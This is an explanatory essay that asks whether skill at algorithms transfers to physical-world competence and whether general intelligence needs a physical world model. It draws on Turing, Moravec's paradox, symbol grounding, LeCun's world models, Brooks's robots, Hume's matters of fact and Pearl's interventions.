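# Does skill with algorithms amount to general intelligence? Digital capability and competence in the physical world

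## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems in late 2026 prove major theorems, rewrite very large programs and do a growing share of the research that improves AI itself, but robots lag well behind. According to *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a November survey of AI systems that sense and act through a body, the literature does not yet show that such systems can operate unattended for long periods across any broad, independently checked domain. A six-year-old in an unfamiliar kitchen can find a glass, fill it and carry it to the table. An AI system may correctly explain how to pick up a glass but be unable to judge its weight, grip it securely or notice that it has begun to slip, according to *Physical AI* (2026), an October monograph by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

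This contrast raises two claims that need to be judged separately, because either could be true without the other. The *transfer claim* is that skill at designing and testing algorithms brings competence on physical problems. The *necessity claim* is that general intelligence requires a model of the physical world and a means of testing that model. If the transfer claim is false and the necessity claim is true, a system could keep proving theorems indefinitely without becoming generally intelligent. If both are false, a system might be generally intelligent but incompetent at physical tasks such as kitchen work. A robot dropping a glass is weak evidence against the transfer claim and has little bearing on the necessity claim.

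*Narrow digital capability* means high skill at tasks that a system carries out entirely in software. A system with this capability may or may not be skilled at other tasks.

Transfer takes two forms. *Direct transfer* means that skill in one domain improves the same system's performance in another. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text and usually gets further training to answer, reason and use tools. One that has learned to find bugs by switching off half a program at a time might trace a dead headlight by halving the circuit in the same way. *Indirect transfer* means that a system skilled at algorithms designs another system, or a learning method, through which that other system acquires a skill the first one lacks. Human researchers already do this kind of design work. *Physical AI* recounts how Tobin and colleagues, in 2017, varied the look of simulated scenes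 so that a vision model trained on them would also work on real robots. An AI system that devised a new technique of this kind would produce physical skill in other systems even if it had none itself.

### What a physical task demands

Suppose a car will not start. Repairing it takes a general method of problem solving: list the possible causes, pick the check that narrows the list most, and change one thing at a time. It also takes a model of the domain, which the method does not supply. For example, rapid clicking and dim lights suggest a weak battery, whereas an engine that turns over briskly but never fires suggests trouble with fuel or spark. The repair also requires *feedback*, a signal that shows a system whether an attempt worked, such as the reading on a voltmeter or the engine catching. Finally, it takes a body with motor skill to reach the terminal behind the bracket and loosen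 a rusted bolt without shearing it.

A mechanic who talks a stranded driver through a repair by telephone has the method and the model, and relies on the driver for the rest. So when an AI system fails at a physical task, the failure alone does not show which of the four was missing. A system that lacks only hands is very different from one that does not know what a battery does.

Repairing a program also takes method, a model of the domain and feedback, but the feedback is far better. A test suite returns results in seconds, and if a change makes things worse, the programmer can restore the old version. *Physical AI* points out that physical systems generally lack an exact and easy reset. A chemical spill, for example, can't be undone by restoring an earlier state. Timing matters too, since a correct estimate of where a falling cup is going is useless once the cup has landed. Inspecting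 an object also often changes it. To find out how soft an object is, a robot has to press it, which may move it.

The four ingredients can come from different sources. RT-2, a robot controller that the same monograph discusses, combines a model of images and text with recordings of robot demonstrations. In experiments, the digital training helped the robot cope with new situations. This is evidence that digital learning can carry over to physical tasks once someone supplies data on movement. But that learning came from images and text, and skill with algorithms may not carry over in the same way.

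### Turing's advice and Moravec's paradox

The lopsidedness of today's AI would probably not have surprised Alan Turing, who had recommended it. In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery* (in Copeland's edition), he imagined replacing a man part by part with cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain, then letting the result roam the countryside to find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but that it would be much too slow and would endanger the public. The machine would also still have no contact with food, sex or sport.

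Turing thought the practical course was to build a brain with hardly any body and look for fields that suited it. He listed five: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He favored games and cryptography, and to a lesser extent translation and mathematics, because "they require little contact with the outside world". Learning a language would be the most impressive achievement, but he suspected that it depended too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. Contrary to his suspicion, language models have since learned language from text without being able to move. Turing did not abandon the embodied approach, however. In 1950 he proposed giving a machine sense organs and teaching it English as one would teach a child, and Proudfoot (2017) traces a line from that proposal to modern robotics.

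In his 1948 report, Turing saw a close parallel between codebreaking and physics. The cipher system corresponds to the laws of the universe, the intercepted messages to the evidence, and the day's key to a physical constant that has to be worked out. If that is right, the two share a method, and a machine's skill at one would partly transfer to the other. But Turing added that digital machinery deals very easily with the subject matter of cryptography and less easily with that of physics.

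Forty years later, the roboticist Hans Moravec described this lopsidedness as a general pattern. He wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was comparatively easy to bring computers to adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This pattern is called *Moravec's paradox*. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives an example. People struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easily draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s.

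Moravec's explanation was that evolution has refined perception and movement for something like a billion years, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old and seems hard only because humans have had so little time to get good at it. Moravec also held that human reasoning works only because much older, mostly unconscious sensorimotor knowledge supports it. This is a version of the necessity claim, at least for humans, and it fits poorly with the idea that reasoning is the easy part.

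In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, and the tasks researchers discuss are not a fair sample. They pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as picking hit songs. Leaving these out produces a negative correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines, whether or not the evolutionary explanation is true. Object recognition was also a standard example of the paradox until deep learning succeeded at it around 2012 and 2013.

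The complaint about sampling seems correct. It reduces the paradox to a record of which well-known problems AI solved first. That record has little power to predict which problems AI will solve next, so it offers no assurance that robotics will stay hard. Narayanan would instead distinguish closed domains, which have fully specified rules, from open ones, and suggests that a shortage of verifiers may be part of what holds AI back. A chess program learns at once whether it has won, but no system can write millions of legal arguments and find out as quickly which ones were good. On this account, quick and accurate feedback explains much of why some tasks are easier for AI than others, and it would explain the early success at games without appeal to a billion years of evolution.

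### Three things called a world model

The necessity claim depends on the term *world model*, which researchers use for several different things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sorts them out with some notation from control theory. At time $t$ the environment $e$ is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the next state follows with some probability:

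$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, e)$$

The agent usually receives only partial observations of the state, so it must rely on its history $h_t$, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far.

In its oldest use, "world model" means a learned approximation of the distribution above, which predicts the effects of actions, such as what happens if the wrench turns this way. Other researchers mean a representation of the current state. The system compresses its history into a summary $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, which might record that a spanner is still under the car although it is now out of view of every camera. Predicting what comes next requires a further component. Others again mean a video generator, which continues a film from the frames so far. Many generators take no account of actions. One of these could continue a film of a pan on a stove convincingly but could not show how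 the scene would have differed if the cook had turned down the flame. Newer systems generate video in response to actions, which blurs the boundary between these uses and is one reason the term has become so ambiguous.

The necessity claim depends on prediction, so a world model here means information inside a system that lets it predict how its environment will change, including in response to the system's own actions. In a *physical world model*, that environment is physical reality, made up of objects, forces, materials and bodies. A chess engine that looks several moves ahead has an excellent world model, but only of the chessboard.

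The information need not sit in a separate part of the system. Zhu contrasts a world model with a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action given the history $h_t$ and the task $g$, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g)$, and observes that a policy may implicitly capture a good deal about its environment. Language models might do the same, because the text they learn to predict is full of actions and their consequences. *Physical AI* likewise grants that digital models pick up useful physical regularities, but treats it as unsettled whether these hold up when a system has to intervene and the objects and conditions change. A system with neither camera nor limbs could therefore, in principle, meet the first half of the necessity claim. The second half, a means of testing the model, is harder to get from text.

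### Whether physical tasks count

General intelligence is, loosely, the ability to solve, or learn to solve, problems across very different domains. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the same ability in a machine. Published definitions disagree about which domains count, and the meaning of the necessity claim depends on the definition. If general intelligence includes making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, the claim is close to true by definition. If only mental work counts, it becomes the more interesting claim that a system needs a model of physical reality even for tasks that involve no physical action.

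OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Plumbing and nursing are economically valuable, but a system could meet this definition without being able to do either if enough of the value lies in other work. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

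They hold that physical ability makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI, while the ability to learn new tasks is. They add that embodiment might turn out to be necessary for the world knowledge that some mental tasks require, which comes close to the necessity claim. One rival proposal they review is a set of five tests from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus: understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, turning mathematical proofs into symbolic form, and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which is the only one that requires a robot.

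Marcus later signed a definition of general intelligence that doesn't include working in a kitchen. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues call an AI generally intelligent if it matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They measure this on ten equally weighted components derived from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based on more than a century of test results. They deliberately omit motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad human abilities from the same line of research. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six of these, including smell, touch and the sense of one's own movement. They do include physical knowledge. For example, one sample question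 is about what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, which a system can answer correctly without ever touching glass.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a more recent framework from Google DeepMind, brings physical ability partly back into the assessment. It divides cognition into ten faculties and compares a system with a sample of adults on each. Control of a body or of robotic actuators falls under "generation", the faculty of producing outputs, along with writing text and operating a computer. The framework places intuitive physics under knowledge and treats carrying out an action as at least partly separable from deciding which action to take. Whether a system with no body could pass depends on how the scores within a faculty are combined, and the paper does not specify a formula.

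In 2019, François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across a chosen scope of tasks, after accounting for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. Physical tasks count if the chosen scope includes them. Under this definition, proving a famous theorem is evidence of skill, but the system's intelligence depends on how efficiently it acquired that skill.

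Most of these definitions use humans as the model of generality. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, 2026) argues that this is a mistake. In the paper's account, evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, and people feel general only because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good by human standards, but an ordinary computer can run a program that plays far better. Many animals also echolocate better than any person can. Goldfeder and colleagues consider it circular to call human abilities general and then use humans as the model of generality.

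Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already replied to the argument in 2025, saying that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence is the ability to act well in every computable environment, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expressed as a formula. Hassabis and Musk argued that brains are general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the idealised all-purpose computer, because with enough time, memory and data they could learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a minute fraction of all possible problems.

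That answer counts against the idea that any intelligence is absolutely general, but it does little to show that one intelligence cannot be more general than another. A person who can learn plumbing, chess and law is more general than a chess engine, however small a share of all possible problems those three make up. The phrase "enough data" in the Hassabis and Musk reply deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because data about the physical world have to come from somewhere, and the necessity claim is partly about where. If humans are specialists and handling objects is just the speciality evolution gave them, then a machine that cannot do it lacks one speciality among a great many, and it is no longer obvious why general intelligence should require it. Goldfeder and colleagues still recommend world models. They would judge an intelligence by how fast it learns new tasks, and they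 argue that fast learning requires strong assumptions about how the world works.

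## The argument that general intelligence needs a model of the physical world

Arguments for the necessity claim are older than language models, and their authors were usually attacking whatever kind of AI was dominant at the time. Assembled from several of them, the case runs as follows:

1. A generally intelligent system can solve problems that arise in physical reality, such as repairing a car or preparing a meal.
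2. Some of these problems do not reduce to manipulating symbols.
3. Solving them takes a model of the physical world.
4. A system that learns only from text does not acquire such a model.
5. So a system that learns only from text is not generally intelligent, however well it proves theorems or writes programs.

The first three lines state the part of the necessity claim that concerns having a model, and the fourth applies it as an objection to language models. The premises vary greatly in strength, and most of the writers who supplied them would not accept the whole list.

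### Skill without rules

In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that solved simple puzzles and proved theorems in elementary logic. They later proposed that manipulating symbols by formal rules is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence, which is nearly the opposite of the claim that general intelligence needs a model of the physical world. Simon predicted that machines would handle the full range of problems open to the human mind "in a visible future". Dreyfus and Dreyfus tell this history in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*. It is an early case of someone wrongly inferring general intelligence from skill at theorems.

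In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recalls that Marvin Minsky, who headed the AI laboratory at MIT, expected a few million facts about objects and their uses to give a machine common sense. Dreyfus replied that the program would also have to work out which facts mattered at a given moment, which was harder than storing them. Minsky suggested "frames", lists of what normally matters in a typical situation such as a birthday party. But a program has to recognise that it is at a birthday party before it can pick the right list, and for that it would need another frame, and so on without end.

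On Dreyfus's account, people escape the regress because their skill consists of seeing what a situation calls for, rather than of stored facts and rules. Experience sharpens this perception. Someone who has learned their way around a city does not look up the route home, because a particular corner looks to them like the place to turn. Paying attention to the rules can even do harm, as when someone hammering starts watching their own hand.

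This was a good prediction about programs with hand-written rules. It applies poorly to neural networks, which learn from examples what to attend to. A language model can answer questions about birthday parties without trouble, though nobody wrote a birthday-party frame for it. The Dreyfus brothers had allowed for this possibility. They criticized the symbol researchers for ignoring the role of pattern recognition in expertise, and they thought the field had dropped learning networks too early. So the premise about symbols holds only in the sense that people cannot write down much of their physical skill as explicit rules. It doesn't follow that a computer cannot acquire the skill another way.

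### Meaning from words alone

If a network can learn without rules, the argument must depend on what the network learns from. The classic statement is the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's *symbol grounding problem*, which asks how the symbols in a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not just to the people who read its output. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) compares the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters that need looking up. Harnad thought this would be impossible for someone learning a first language, but hard and perhaps possible for someone learning a second, since codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by relying on a language and a world they already knew.

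His solution requires less contact with the world than the problem seems to demand, because only a small base vocabulary has to be grounded directly and other words can be defined in terms of it. A system would first form image-like copies of what its senses take in, which would let it tell two horses apart. It would then learn the features that separate horses from everything else and name the category. With enough such names, it could learn new ones from sentences alone, as a child who knows horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without seeing one.

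*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed the objection only at symbolic AI. Others have since extended it, including *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which teaches that text is ungrounded too because words are also symbols. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) holds that ChatGPT does not understand because it lacks any direct grounding in sensing and movement, but he concedes that nobody can honestly deny being surprised by what it can do. If an ungrounded system performs this well, grounding may be necessary for understanding words but not for using them competently, and the necessity claim is about competence.

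The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller do make a claim about competence. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, treat meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

whose members are pairs $(e, i)$ of an expression $e$ and an intention $i$ that a speaker can use it to convey. Ordinary training text contains only the expressions. A learner that sees nothing else has one column of a two-column table, and Bender and Koller argue that no quantity of entries in the first column will reveal the second.

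"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages by undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the line and starts answering in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other islander describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send back stock praise, because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. When a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to offer.

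The thought experiment came with predictions that have held up poorly. Bender and Koller prompted GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, with the bear emergency and got useless advice, such as punching the bear and running to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that neither GPT-2 nor any other pure language model could do the sum. GPT-3, which appeared the same year as their paper, was trained only to predict text and added two-digit numbers almost without error.

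The argument goes wrong because its two-column picture leaves out how much expressions reveal about each other. People write about a shared world, so its regularities show up in their writing. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), by the philosopher David Chalmers, reviews some evidence that a language model trained only on text arranges colours and spatial directions internally in almost the same pattern as a model also trained on images. Chalmers adds that a language community can supply the link between word and thing. A person who has only read about Barack Obama can still think about him, because the name passed from people who met him to people who wrote about him. Text alone would still leave gaps. A mind without senses might use "red" correctly without fully grasping what red is, and it would not know how to ride a bicycle.

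In replying to objections, Bender and Koller allow that the "world" a sentence is about may be abstract, such as a computer's file system. They also allow that a learner able to interpret unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, would have partial grounding. By that standard, an AI system that writes and runs code is grounded in the world of programs, since it can observe what its code does. A system could therefore be excellent at algorithms even if the grounding argument were entirely right. But running programs does not ground words for physical things, such as "coconut", which is a reason to doubt that skill with algorithms transfers to the physical world.

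### What pen and paper leave out

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student in computer science at Brown University, combined most of these arguments in *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient in 2025. His definition requires AGI to be able to solve problems that originate in physical reality, such as repairing a car, untying a knot and preparing food. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, because the board and discs are just convenient markers for an abstract position, but nobody can sweep a floor, wash dishes or drive a car that way. Spiegel concludes that such tasks require a physical conception of the world that goes beyond anything people can say about it.

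Spiegel next considers how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, so the model keeps only the information that helps with this. It will probably learn a shortcut if that is easier than learning a world model, as one network trained on lists of Othello moves seems to have done. Spiegel gives the example "The fridge is in the apple", a grammatical sentence that people reject because they know that fridges are bigger than apples. A system that had never seen either could treat "the fridge" and "the apple" as separate grammatical categories and learn a rule that allows only the apple to be in the fridge. Given enough text, it could learn such a rule for every combination and be mistaken for a system that knew about size.

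The contrast with pen and paper is weaker evidence than it appears. A driverless car converts camera readings into numbers, computes with them, and sends other numbers to the steering and brakes. The computation between the camera and the controls is symbol manipulation in the broad sense that applies to all digital computing. Pen and paper lack the connections to a camera and controls. Spiegel's examples do support a claim about data: a verbal description of driving omits things a driver needs, such as how the pedal feels when the tyres begin to slide on wet leaves. People rarely write such things down, and mostly can't.

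The shortcut argument can also support the opposite conclusion, because a fact about the world is sometimes simpler to learn than a set of separate rules. For 10,000 nouns, a rule for every ordered pair, saying whether the first thing fits inside the second, would require about 100 million rules. Storing one rough size for each noun would require only 10,000 numbers and a way to compare them. Pressure to predict text using little stored information should therefore favour tricks where the text is narrow and something more like a world model where it is broad. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two a given network has learned, because arguments about the training objective cannot settle it.

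Spiegel anticipates the obvious reply that AI systems no longer learn only from text. Chalmers had already observed in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that models which take in images and control bodies have elements of both sensory and bodily grounding. Designers typically build a separate component for each kind of data and then map everything into one shared space of vectors. Spiegel objects that this space leaves important details to the component that decodes each kind of output, so the system may never form a single coherent concept of, say, a cup. He would rather have one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for writing, handling objects and moving about.

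These may be sound complaints about engineering, but they don't support the premise about text. Spiegel's preferred design is also a learning system that runs on a computer, so he is disputing how a machine should get physical knowledge, not whether it could have it. RT-2, the robot controller that drew on images and text from the web, suggests that even the design he dislikes can transfer some of that knowledge to a robot.

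### Predicting the world instead of the next word

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, bases his case more on statistics than on meaning. He left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models, with a reported $1 billion in initial funding. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that language had turned out to be easy for machines but the real world had not. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), his evidence is that no robot can do a job it hasn't been trained for and no car can drive itself everywhere, yet a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He thinks next-word prediction works well for programming and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

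Predicting images is harder than predicting text partly because there are far more possibilities. A language model can list every token that might come next, perhaps 100,000 of them, and give each a probability. No system can do this for images, since even a grey image 100 pixels square, with 256 shades, has about $10^{24{,}000}$ possible versions. A network that must output a single prediction tends to average the possible futures and produce a blur. Much of the detail is also unpredictable and useless. A driver needs to know where a cyclist is heading, but not how each leaf on the trees behind will move.

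LeCun's remedy is to predict a summary of the scene in place of the scene itself. An encoder $\phi$ turns an observation $x_t$ into an abstract state $z_t$, and a predictor $f$ estimates the state that would follow an action $a_t$:

$$z_t = \phi(x_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t)$$

Training should lead the encoder to discard information about the leaves and keep information about the cyclist. To plan, the system applies $f$ repeatedly to predict the result of each candidate sequence of actions before acting, then chooses the sequence whose predicted final state is closest to the goal.

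This is a reasonable research programme, but it has two weak points as an argument that general intelligence needs a model of the physical world. First, the teenager's few hours at the wheel follow some sixteen years of moving about and watching things move. LeCun himself stressed the value of such experience at a conference in Paris in July, saying that a small child picks up more knowledge of the world simply by looking around than a language model gets from everything written on the internet (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The comparison therefore shows the value of earlier experience but leaves open what form the resulting knowledge must take. Second, "predictable sequences" is an odd description of mathematics, since a proof that nobody has found in a century is not a predictable string of symbols. Narayanan's explanation, that AI does best where it can check its answers quickly,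 fits mathematics and programming better.

### Brooks's robots without models

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who worked at MIT from the 1980s, rejected the premise that physical problems demand a model. He agreed that intelligence needs a body, and he agreed with LeCun's ordering of the problems, since he regarded perception and movement as the necessary basis for anything higher. But he held that "the best model of the world is the world itself", a line that Dreyfus quotes. He thought a robot should not carry an internal description of its surroundings, because the description would go out of date as soon as something moved, so his robots kept consulting their sensors instead.

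Spiegel's own example of sweeping a floor supports Brooks. The early Roomba vacuum cleaners, made by a company Brooks co-founded, had no map of the room. They spiralled, followed walls and changed direction when they bumped into furniture, and they got the floor reasonably clean. Spiegel partly allows for this, because he leaves open whether a physical conception of the world has to be an explicit model or could be a *value function*, a learned estimate of how promising a situation is, which need not involve predicting what will happen next.

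Dreyfus, who welcomed the rejection of internal models, thought Brooks's robots were too simple to prove much. Like ants, they reacted to a few fixed features of their environment, so they never had to decide what was relevant. Brooks then moved on to Cog, a humanoid robot that was meant to talk and handle objects. By Dreyfus's account it met none of its goals, and it ended up in a museum. Brooks wondered whether researchers were missing something fundamental about living systems.

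A more direct objection is that the world can serve as its own model only for questions about the present. Sensors show where a board is, but they can't show that a cut will leave it too short until the carpenter has made the cut, when it is too late. A robot can do without prediction as long as its mistakes do little harm and it can correct them as it goes. That holds for vacuuming, but not for cutting, pouring, or carrying a wardrobe down a staircase. Brooks's dissent therefore limits the premise without refuting it. It limits the premise even less if "world model" is defined broadly, since a trained controller might contain the necessary predictions without any component that an engineer could identify.

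### Whether abstract reasoning needs the physical world

All of this leaves the first premise, which Spiegel makes true by definition and which anyone who counts only mental work can reject.

A bolder argument avoids this stalemate by claiming that mathematics and programming grow out of dealings with the physical world. Programmers store data in "stacks" and "queues", ideas taken from piles of plates and lines of people. Students grasp why three vectors in a plane can't all be independent by picturing arrows. Even imaginary numbers developed from counting objects, by way of multiplication, powers and roots. According to the argument, someone who knows only the most abstract ideas can apply the formulas but will not know when they stop making sense, and will never invent anything important. Moravec similarly views human reasoning as resting on old sensorimotor knowledge. If the argument were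 right, general intelligence would require a model of the physical world even under a definition that excluded every physical task.

The history is plausible, but an idea's origin does not determine what a learner needs in order to have it. A stack is a list in which the last item in is the first item out, and a program can use that rule without having seen a stack of plates. Language models also pose a problem for the argument, because they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. If they did so with little grasp of the physical world, then advanced mathematics doesn't require one. If instead their training, most of it on text, gave them the grasp they needed, then the premise that text cannot supply a physical model is doubtful. Many of these models have also trained on images, which weakens the second objection, but the images may not have contributed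 much. Chalmers notes that the text-only and image-reading versions of GPT-4 got very similar scores on law exams and other standardised tests.

People who have never had the use of their arms or legs learn to speak, reason and do mathematics, so thought doesn't require skilled movement. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, wrote books. Her case shows less than people sometimes claim because, as Chalmers points out, she had touch, taste, smell and the sense of her own body, and she was not deaf or blind from birth. He knows of no human who has lacked every sense from the start, and he thinks it very likely that such a person would never learn to think. The human cases therefore show that a mind can do without any particular limb, and without sight or hearing, but not that it could do without all contact with the world.

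Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that thought is possible without senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or mental images and that proves there are infinitely many primes. He finds nothing incoherent in this and argues that the main theories tying thought to the body show at most that *some* thought depends on sensing. A pure thinker could also form hypotheses about an outside world, as structures of quantities and laws, though it would have very little evidence for choosing among them. Whether or not one trusts such thought experiments, the burden of proof seems to lie with those who say that arithmetic requires senses.

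### The version that survives

The necessity claim holds in a conditional form. A system needs information that predicts how physical things behave if the right answer to a problem depends on that behaviour and the system cannot just act and correct itself as it goes. This covers plenty of desk work. An engineer specifying a beam or a doctor choosing a dose needs a physical model as much as a carpenter does. Definitions of general intelligence that leave out motor skill can still include physical knowledge, as Hendrycks and colleagues do with their question about the dropped bottle. A system that met such a definition would need some kind of physical world model.

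This is much less than the argument's supporters want. It does not require a body, senses or a separate module that simulates physics. It also does not apply to number theory or rule out text as a source. The premise that text cannot supply a physical model is the weakest of the four. The defensible version is only that text supplies an incomplete model, with little information about forces, timing and touch.

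A model drawn from text also depends on what people noticed and wrote down, including their mistakes, and more text of the same kind will not fix this flaw. Suppose a system predicts that a certain glue will hold at forty degrees below zero, and nobody has published a test at that temperature. The prediction may be right, but published text cannot confirm it.

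## The argument that some questions can be settled only by experiment

Whether a glue holds at forty degrees below zero is what the philosopher David Hume called a *matter of fact*. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, part of a book from 1748, he contrasted matters of fact with *relations of ideas*, such as the truths of geometry and arithmetic. Thought alone can establish a relation of ideas, and Euclid's theorems would be just as certain in a universe without triangles. But the opposite of a matter of fact never involves a contradiction, so nobody can refute "the sun will not rise tomorrow" by finding an inconsistency in it.

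Some questions about programs can be settled by proof, and others only by experiment. A mathematician can prove that a sorting algorithm always puts a list in order, and a computer can check the proof. How many seconds the algorithm takes on a particular chip is what Hume called a matter of fact, which has to be learned from experience, and so is the strength of a new alloy. Hume imagined Adam with perfect powers of reasoning but no experience, and held that he could not have worked out from the look of water that it would drown him. He also held that, without experience, nothing about an unsupported stone suggests that it will move down rather than up. Mathematics helps an engineer apply a law of motion, but Hume argued that abstract reasoning "could never lead us one step towards the knowledge of it".

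Hume's distinction shows that some evidence from the world is necessary, but not how much. Once people have measured the relevant laws and materials, calculation can replace many trials, so engineers don't have to build several bridges to find one that stands. Experiments can settle a question by making one explanation far more likely than its rivals, but they can't provide the certainty of a proof. As Hume pointed out, the fact that bread has nourished people so far does not prove that the next loaf will.

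### Watching and intervening

Some questions remain unanswered no matter how much evidence an observer collects. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, distinguishes seeing that something has a certain value from setting it to that value. Setting it is an *intervention*, which he writes as "do".

Suppose a sealed machine has two lamps, A and B. Each is on (1) or off (0) with equal chance, and they agree 90% of the time. Anyone who watches will see both on in 45% of cases, both off in 45%, and each of the two mismatches in 5%. Perhaps A causes B, so that B copies A nine times in ten, or perhaps B causes A. Either way,

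$$P(B=1 \mid A=1) = P(A=1 \mid B=1) = 0.9$$

Now someone opens the machine and switches A on by hand:

$$P(B=1 \mid do(A=1)) = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } A \text{ causes } B \\ 0.5 & \text{if } B \text{ causes } A \end{cases}$$

If B causes A, forcing A on overrides B's influence, and B goes on lighting up half the time as it always did.

A million observations of the lamps would not change the odds between these two explanations. Ten interventions on A could nearly settle the question, since B lighting up in nine of them would be about 40 times as probable if A causes B as if B causes A. Intelligence would not help someone who could only watch, because the observations fit both explanations equally well, but it would help in choosing the interventions. For example, a hidden switch might drive both lamps. B would then light up with probability 0.5 when A is set, just as it would if B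 causes A, so telling these two possibilities apart would require setting B too.

The example is deliberately difficult for an observer. In other cases, timing and extra variables often reveal causes without intervention, and Newton worked out gravitation largely from the orbits of planets that nobody could move. People can also learn from other people's interventions. Reading that someone switched A on a hundred times and B followed ninety times is as informative as watching it happen, and much of the scientific literature consists of such reports. So the system that answers a question need not be the one that ran the experiment. The necessity claim's demand for a means of testing therefore applies only where nobody has yet run the deciding test, as with the glue.

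### Testing a program and testing a material

The deciding test is usually much easier to run in software. The table compares a test of a sorting program with a test of whether a glue holds in extreme cold.

| | Sorting program | Glue at −40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one test | Almost nothing | Materials, a cold chamber and somebody's time |
| Speed | Milliseconds | Days for the glue to cure, or years if the question is how it ages |
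| Resetting | The tester runs it again from an identical state | Each test destroys a joint, and the next joint is never quite the same |
| Noise | The same input normally gives the same output | Results vary with damp, dust and the person applying the glue |
| What the tester can see | Every variable at every step | The force at which the joint broke, but not what went wrong inside it |

Engineers work differently when tests are hard to repeat. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts software with space probes. Software engineers constantly produce things that don't quite work and then fix whatever is most broken. Engineers who build probes spend a long time getting the craft exactly right, and they include general-purpose instruments that they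 can control from Earth if someone thinks of a new experiment. A system that has learned from millions of easily repeated tests has had little reason to learn how to get the most out of a single test.

Machine-learning research falls between proving theorems and laboratory work. It takes place in software, but researchers usually cannot prove in advance which of two ways of training a network will work better. A training run can take days, and its result varies with the random numbers used to start it. Researchers therefore have to choose which comparisons to make, decide how many times to repeat them, and judge whether a small improvement is just luck. An AI system that does this well has practised designing experiments, which proving theorems does not require. Part of that skill could plausibly carry over to a laboratory, but the system would still lack knowledge of physical materials,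 such as the fact that damp spoils a glue joint.

There is some evidence that language models can design experiments to investigate unfamiliar laws. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a system called Albert, in which a language model takes turns as theorist, director and technician. ARIA, a British research funding agency, put Albert in five virtual worlds, each with around five invented laws and a few simulated instruments, and allowed it up to 24 hours to submit a theory. In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world of causal relationships, Gemini found every law and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five laws in ecology, physics or genetics.

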